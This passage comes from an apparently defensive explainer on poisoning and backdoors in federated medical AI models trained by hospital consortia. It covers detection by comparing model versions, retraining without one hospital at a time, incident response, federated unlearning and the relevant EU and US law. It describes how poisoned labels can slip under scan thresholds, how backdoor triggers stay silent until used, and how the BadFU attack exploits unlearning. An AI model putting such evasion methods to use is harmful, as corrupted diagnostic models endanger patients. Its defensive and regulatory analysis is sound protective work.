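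A single hospital could easily have the same problem. Suppose E has 80 genuine pneumonia cases, and an insider adds the square to 100 normal X-rays and labels them "pneumonia". The poisoned images are only 1% of the federation's cases, but they outnumber E's genuine pneumonia cases. The genuine cases are now the smaller group, at 44% of the class, so the scan flags neither group.

### Can disagreement between versions raise the alarm?

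When the consortium compares a new version of the model with the old one, it should look at both the totals and the patients whose results changed. A version that fixes 12 errors and makes 12 new ones has the same accuracy as the old one, but the new errors might all affect one group of patients.

Abtahi and colleagues propose making this comparison permanent. Under MEDLEY, their proposal, a hospital would run several models side by side, such as the current version, the two before it and models from other vendors. Staff would first measure how often the models normally disagree, then look for unusual patterns, such as a sudden rise in disagreement about one demographic group. For federated learning, data stewards would monitor which hospitals' local models disagree most with the rest.

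Nobody has tested whether this detects poisoning. Abtahi and colleagues label every configuration "unvalidated" and leave open how much computing it would take, how many alerts it would produce and how many of those would be false.

A better model will also disagree with an older one, so disagreement alone does not show that a model is corrupted. One suggestion is that when models of different designs agree with one another but differ from older versions, the change is probably legitimate. That reasoning is less reliable in a federation, where models of different designs may all have learned from the same hospital's corrupted data. A backdoor would also cause no disagreement until someone used its trigger.

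### Does the fault disappear when one hospital is left out?

If the checks find a fault, retraining the model without each hospital in turn can help to locate its source. Suppose hospitals A to E train a shared model, and adding a white square to normal X-rays makes it label 41% of them "pneumonia". Leaving out A, B, C or D alone barely changes that rate, but leaving out E lowers it to 6%, which is similar to a clean model's rate, so the backdoor almost certainly came from E.

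To check for general damage to the model, the consortium trains it with and without one hospital and compares the accuracy of the two versions at the remaining hospitals. Leaving out an honest hospital usually makes the model slightly worse or changes little. If the model improves by more than the normal variation between runs, the missing hospital's data needs checking, though the cause may be that its patients are very different from those elsewhere.

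Retraining without each hospital in turn takes five extra runs if there are five hospitals. The test also fails if the fault comes from several hospitals or from the starting model. *ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examines language model training in which every site is honest but has collected some poisoned records from outside. Backdoor behaviour began when about 2% of the records were poisoned. Leaving out any one site would hardly change that percentage.

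When 10% of the records were poisoned, triggers worked 91% to almost 100% of the time, and an existing filter reduced this only to between 22% and 92%. Zhao and colleagues got better results by having sites share summaries of their records' gradients. This method identified at least 92% of the poisoned records, but they did not test it on medical images.

### What should happen after an alarm?

The consortium should agree on its response in advance, including who can stop training and who can withdraw a model already in use.

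1. **Hold the round.** The coordinator stops combining updates and sends out no new model.
2. **Keep the evidence.** The coordinator copies the logs, updates and past models. The suspected hospital copies its training machine's disk before anyone reinstalls software, along with the frozen list of cases.
3. **Look for the cause.** The hospital repeats its training for the suspicious round on a clean machine, with the same records, software and random seed. If the new update matches the one it sent, apart from small rounding differences, the cause is probably in the records or the approved code. If it doesn't match, something changed the update or the training, and the hospital should treat the machine as hacked until it finds an innocent explanation.
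4. **Roll back.** The coordinator restores the last model from before the fault began, which may be much earlier than the alarm. If the alarm came in round 12 but the bad updates began in round 7, it restores the model from the end of round 6.
5. **Tell clinical users.** If doctors already use the model, they need to know which version is affected, since when, which patients might have received wrong results and what to use instead. This should not wait until the consortium knows whether the cause was an error or an attack.

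Matching updates don't rule out an attack, because an insider may have changed the records. The hospital should check who edited any faulty records and whether the errors follow a pattern that would benefit someone.

#### Removing a hospital's influence

If the fault was there from the first round, there is no clean model to restore. The surest remedy is to retrain from a trusted starting model without the faulty records, or without the whole hospital if nobody can identify those records. Federated unlearning is meant to get the same result faster by changing the existing model. *FedUHB* (2024) describes two methods that rely on stored training history. FedRecover uses that history to estimate the updates needed to rebuild the model, and FedEraser adjusts updates saved at chosen intervals. Neither method can be used if the coordinator kept no history.

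Results vary widely between methods. In *FedCARE* (2026), the paper's own method and FedOSD both reduced a backdoor's success rate to 0%, but MoDe and NoT left it above 25%. In a separate test that removed one class of everyday images, FedCARE took about 5 minutes, compared with 2 hours and 23 minutes for full retraining.

*Asynchronous Federated Unlearning with Invariance Calibration for Medical Imaging* (2026) used a backdoor to mark one site's contribution and then removed that site's influence. Afterwards, the model responded to the backdoor's trigger about as rarely as a model retrained without the site.

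The researchers in these experiments could measure whether the trigger still worked because they knew what it was. A hospital that doesn't know the trigger can't run this test. Reese and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to remove a backdoor completely without harming the model's normal performance.

Some hospitals adapt a large medical model by training only its "prompt", a small set of numbers that steers the rest of the network. *BAPLe++* (Khan, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) repaired a backdoored prompt by training a new one on a small set of clean cases while pushing it away from the old one. Across chest X-ray and pathology datasets, this weakened backdoors more consistently than four image-filtering methods did. The repair would not help if the backdoor were in the rest of the network.

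Attackers can also exploit unlearning. In *BadFU* (2025), an attacker used camouflage records to hide a backdoor, then asked for those records to be removed. With one unlearning method, this raised the backdoor's success rate from 15% to 86%. A consortium should repeat its release checks after any unlearning. For a small group of hospitals whose training takes only a few days, full retraining is usually better.

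## What do laws and standards require?

As of December 2026, no EU or US rule appears to require a specific poisoning test for hospital federations. The EU's AI Act will require makers of high-risk medical AI to guard against poisoning from August 2028. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends considering the risk of poisoning. Both mainly concern whoever puts a model on the market, so they largely leave out a consortium that does only research, although privacy law applies to research too.

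### What does the AI Act say about poisoning?

According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must have measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on the training data (data poisoning) or on pre-trained components (model poisoning).

Federated learning researchers usually use "model poisoning" to mean altered updates instead. If an intruder multiplies hospital E's update by 12.5, the attack fits neither of the Act's labels. Article 15 also contains a more general duty to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter a system's performance, which probably covers the intruder. This duty is harder to apply to a dishonest hospital, because the hospital is an authorised participant. The closest rule for accidents such as a faulty export is Article 10, which requires training data to be as free of errors as possible.

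*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in Article 15. Abtahi and colleagues object that the Act does not specifically require adversarial testing. They are right in the sense that Article 15 names the attacks but does not specify which tests to run, how strong the simulated attacks should be, or what counts as a pass.

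#### When does Article 15 apply to medical devices?

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules for medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. The stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules cover AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if an outside body must assess the device. They probably cover most diagnostic software.

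Devices already on the market by August 2028 are exempt until their design changes significantly. A pneumonia model launched in 2027 could therefore stay on sale after that date without meeting Article 15. It is unclear whether retraining the same network on new cases would count as a significant change.

Article 15 of the AI Act may never apply in full to medical devices. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product laws protect people equally well, and it can limit the Act's requirements in those cases.

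A bigger change, now under negotiation, would move medical devices from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's list of product laws. The Commission proposed it in December 2025. Products under Section A laws must meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly, while products under Section B laws mostly need not. Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* explains that the high-risk requirements would no longer apply to medical devices after the move, although the Commission could adopt specific ones later. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* gives the same interpretation.

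Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) criticised a parallel attempt in Parliament to make the same move by amending the bill that became the July regulation. It argued that devices would still be labelled "high-risk" but would lose the obligations that give the label meaning. The attempt failed. According to the industry's account in MedTech Europe's *News AI Digital Health Newsletter*, Parliament wanted a single set of rules for devices, but the Council, which represents national governments, insisted on keeping both sets.

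The July regulation moved machinery to Section B, but it also requires the Commission to add matching AI requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028. For medical devices, the proposal would allow the Commission to add such requirements but not require it to. If the proposal passes unchanged, the duty to guard against poisoning could disappear with no replacement.

Parliament and the Council must still agree on a text, and medical devices stay in Section A until they do. The Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a progress report from June, records that several governments support the move and that some want to give the Commission more power to set AI requirements. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported in November that Parliament would vote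 in December. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal.

### What do the EU's device and health data rules add?

The Medical Device Regulation already requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, including risk management, information security and validation, although it doesn't mention poisoning. Manufacturers must also report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, or within 10 if a patient has died.

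The regulation has lighter rules for devices that a hospital makes for its own use, as long as it doesn't transfer them to another legal entity. A consortium of separate hospitals would have trouble meeting that condition, because every member receives the shared model. If the members want to use the model on patients, one organisation will probably have to act as the manufacturer.

The European Health Data Space regulation of 2025 will let approved users analyse health data for purposes that include training and testing algorithms. Most of these rules apply from March 2029. Users will work in secure environments that log who accessed the data and what they did, which would help an investigation. Some datasets will need a quality label that covers, for example, completeness and accuracy. None of these measures checks whether a model update has been tampered with. Abtahi and colleagues want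 the Commission to add robust aggregation and adversarial testing to the detailed rules due by March 2027.

### What does the FDA ask for?

FDA guidance is advisory, but the laws behind it are binding.

| Document | Status | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | Binding law, in effect since 2023 | A plan for finding and fixing security flaws, secure development and a list of software components, for devices that can connect to the internet |
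| Guidance on cybersecurity in medical devices | Final in 2023, revised in 2025; advisory | A threat model, a security risk assessment and security testing |
| Guidance on AI-enabled device software | Issued as a draft in January 2025; advisory | An account of AI-specific threats, with data poisoning named as one |
| Guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI | Final in December 2024, reissued in 2025; advisory | A description of planned changes, a protocol for making them and an assessment of their effects |

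Only the AI guidance explicitly addresses data poisoning. A manufacturer should check for a final version of that guidance before preparing a submission. The cybersecurity guidance covers the device and the systems connected to it, so a manufacturer might leave the federation's training network out of its threat model. The manufacturer should include that network, because an intruder there can corrupt the model before the device exists.

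Abtahi and colleagues say US rules focus on whether a device's performance drifts over time rather than whether it resists attack. The draft AI guidance weakens this criticism a little because it recommends that manufacturers consider poisoning, but it does not require them to test for it.

The US has also not settled how to regulate models that hospitals build for themselves. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* describes a proposal by Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, for a separate law on models that academic medical centres develop and use. Gottlieb thinks these models should be neither regulated as commercial devices nor left unregulated.

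#### Can a federated model be updated without a new review?

A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review for a significant change to a device. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA reviews certain future changes in advance, and the manufacturer can make them without another submission.

For a federated model, such a plan would cover released versions rather than individual training rounds. Suppose a manufacturer wants to retrain the pneumonia model every year on new cases from the same five hospitals. The plan could specify the data checks, the combining rule, the pass marks and the outside test hospital. The manufacturer would release a new version to replace the old one only if it passed.

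The manufacturer would probably need a new submission to add a sixth hospital with a different scanner or to replace FedAvg with the median, unless the plan already described the change. The plan should also cover retraining without one of the hospitals. Otherwise, the manufacturer might have to wait for a review before releasing a model free of a poisoned site's influence.

The AI Act has a similar rule. Changes that the manufacturer specified at the first assessment don't require a new one.

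### What does NIST offer testers?

NIST's guidance is voluntary. Its taxonomy of attacks sorts poisoning into attacks that ruin the whole model, attacks on a few chosen cases, backdoors, and direct changes to the model. It also sorts attackers by what they know and control.

Testers can use these categories to look for gaps in their list of planted faults. For instance, the minimum catalogue for rehearsals has no fault that targets a few chosen cases without a trigger, such as one that makes the model misread a particular patient's scans. The taxonomy doesn't specify how much of each fault to plant or what counts as a pass.

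NIST also publishes Dioptra, free software for measuring how attacks affect a model. NIST's work on privacy-preserving federated learning includes a series of articles written with the UK government, and it has separate guidelines for evaluating differential privacy. The articles and guidelines are mostly about preventing leaks, so they are more useful for choosing privacy protections than for testing integrity.

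### Does privacy law shield attackers?

Abtahi and colleagues argue that HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, make poisoning harder to detect. In their 2025 preprint, they wrote that these laws "paradoxically might shield attackers from detection". The journal version is milder and describes "substantive operational hurdles rather than insurmountable legal barriers".

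In their main example, hundreds of recruits visit clinics and recite false histories. To notice the pattern, someone would have to compare visits by many patients, possibly across institutions. They say most institutions avoid such analysis for fear of breaking the rules.

HIPAA and the GDPR permit much of this work and require some of it. HIPAA lets a hospital use its own records for quality assessment without asking each patient, and its Security Rule requires the hospital to protect electronic records from improper alteration. The GDPR requires security measures that protect the integrity of personal data.

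Abtahi and colleagues also say that the GDPR requires explicit consent for automated pattern analysis with legal or similarly significant effects. That rule concerns automated decisions about a person, and consent is only one of its exceptions. Removing a suspicious X-ray from a training set is not such a decision, though flagging someone as a fake patient and refusing them an appointment might be.

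The difficulty depends on the check.

| Check | HIPAA | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital looks for altered labels in its own records | Permitted as quality assessment | Permitted with a legal basis, such as the duty to keep data secure, and a ground for using health data |
| Hospitals compare total counts and test scores | Not restricted if the figures identify nobody | Not restricted if the figures identify nobody |
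| An outside auditor views a sample of scans | Needs a contract, or a data set without direct identifiers and an agreement on its use | Needs a contract and a ground such as research or the quality of care, often based on national law |
| Someone looks for the same patient at several hospitals | Usually needs a contract or a review board's approval | Needs the same grounds as an audit, and probably a formal assessment of the risks |

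Most of the checks in earlier sections are of the first two kinds. Institutions can even share scans, as 16 did after the tumour contest that Zenk and colleagues ran.

The law can still slow an investigation. Five hospitals may each need a legal opinion before an auditor can look at any scans, and national rules differ within the EU. Public hospitals in the EU often can't rely on "legitimate interests", one of the legal grounds that Abtahi and colleagues cite, because the GDPR doesn't let public authorities use it when carrying out their tasks. Abtahi and colleagues project that privacy law could delay detection in the European Health Data Space by 12 to 24 months, but nobody has measured how much delay it causes.

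Secure aggregation may be a bigger obstacle than either law. Neither law explicitly requires it, so a consortium that uses it is choosing to give up access to individual updates for the sake of privacy.

Since July 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed a wider range of organisations to use sensitive data, under strict conditions, to find and correct bias. A hospital could therefore check whether the model misses pneumonia more often in one ethnic group, which would also reveal an attack aimed at that group. Other parties must not have access to the data, so each hospital would have to run the check itself.

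### Who answers for a poisoned model?

The manufacturer is the most exposed to action by regulators and injured patients, even if a hospital caused the fault. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Under it, an injured patient must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The manufacturer's liability is not reduced if a third party, such as a hacker, contributed to the harm. In the US, liability depends largely on state law.

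A hospital is responsible for its own records and security. If an intruder alters patient records, this may count as a data breach under the GDPR even if nothing leaks, because the definition includes unlawful alteration. The hospital then has 72 hours to notify the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. A hospital that uses a model on patients also has duties of care as a user, whoever trained the model.

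A coordinator that sells the model under its own name is the manufacturer. One that only runs the server is liable mainly under its contracts and for its own negligence. If the source of a fault is unknown, the manufacturer may have to compensate patients without being able to recover the money from anyone.

### What should a consortium agreement fix?

The members should settle these matters in a contract before the first round, since the law leaves most of them open.

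| Matter | A possible term |
|---|---|
| Roles | One named organisation is the manufacturer, and another may run the server |
| Audit of hospitals | An independent auditor can view a random sample of records on site and have the hospital repeat a suspicious round |
| Audit of the coordinator | Hospitals can inspect the weights, the code and the record of rejected updates |
| Hidden updates | If the consortium uses secure aggregation, the contract states what the coordinator can examine after an alarm |
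| Duty to report | A hospital reports a suspected intrusion or data fault to the other members within 24 hours |
| Records | Every member keeps its logs and frozen case lists for as long as the model is in use, and for an agreed period afterwards |
| Costs | The contract states who pays for retraining and for claims by patients |

The 24-hour limit leaves the others time to meet their own legal deadlines. A hospital should not face a penalty for promptly reporting an honest mistake, because penalties may lead staff to hide mistakes.

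The terms for expelling a hospital need the most careful wording. An unusual update should justify a pause and an investigation but never expulsion, since honest hospitals also send unusual updates. Reasonable grounds for expulsion include falsifying a case count, refusing an audit and repeatedly failing to fix a known fault. The hospital should see the evidence and have a chance to reply, and someone who doesn't compete with it should decide whether to expel it.

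The contract should also state whether an expelled hospital can keep using the model, and whether the other hospitals will retrain it without the expelled hospital's data. If the expelled hospital's patients already depend on the model, withdrawing access immediately could harm them.
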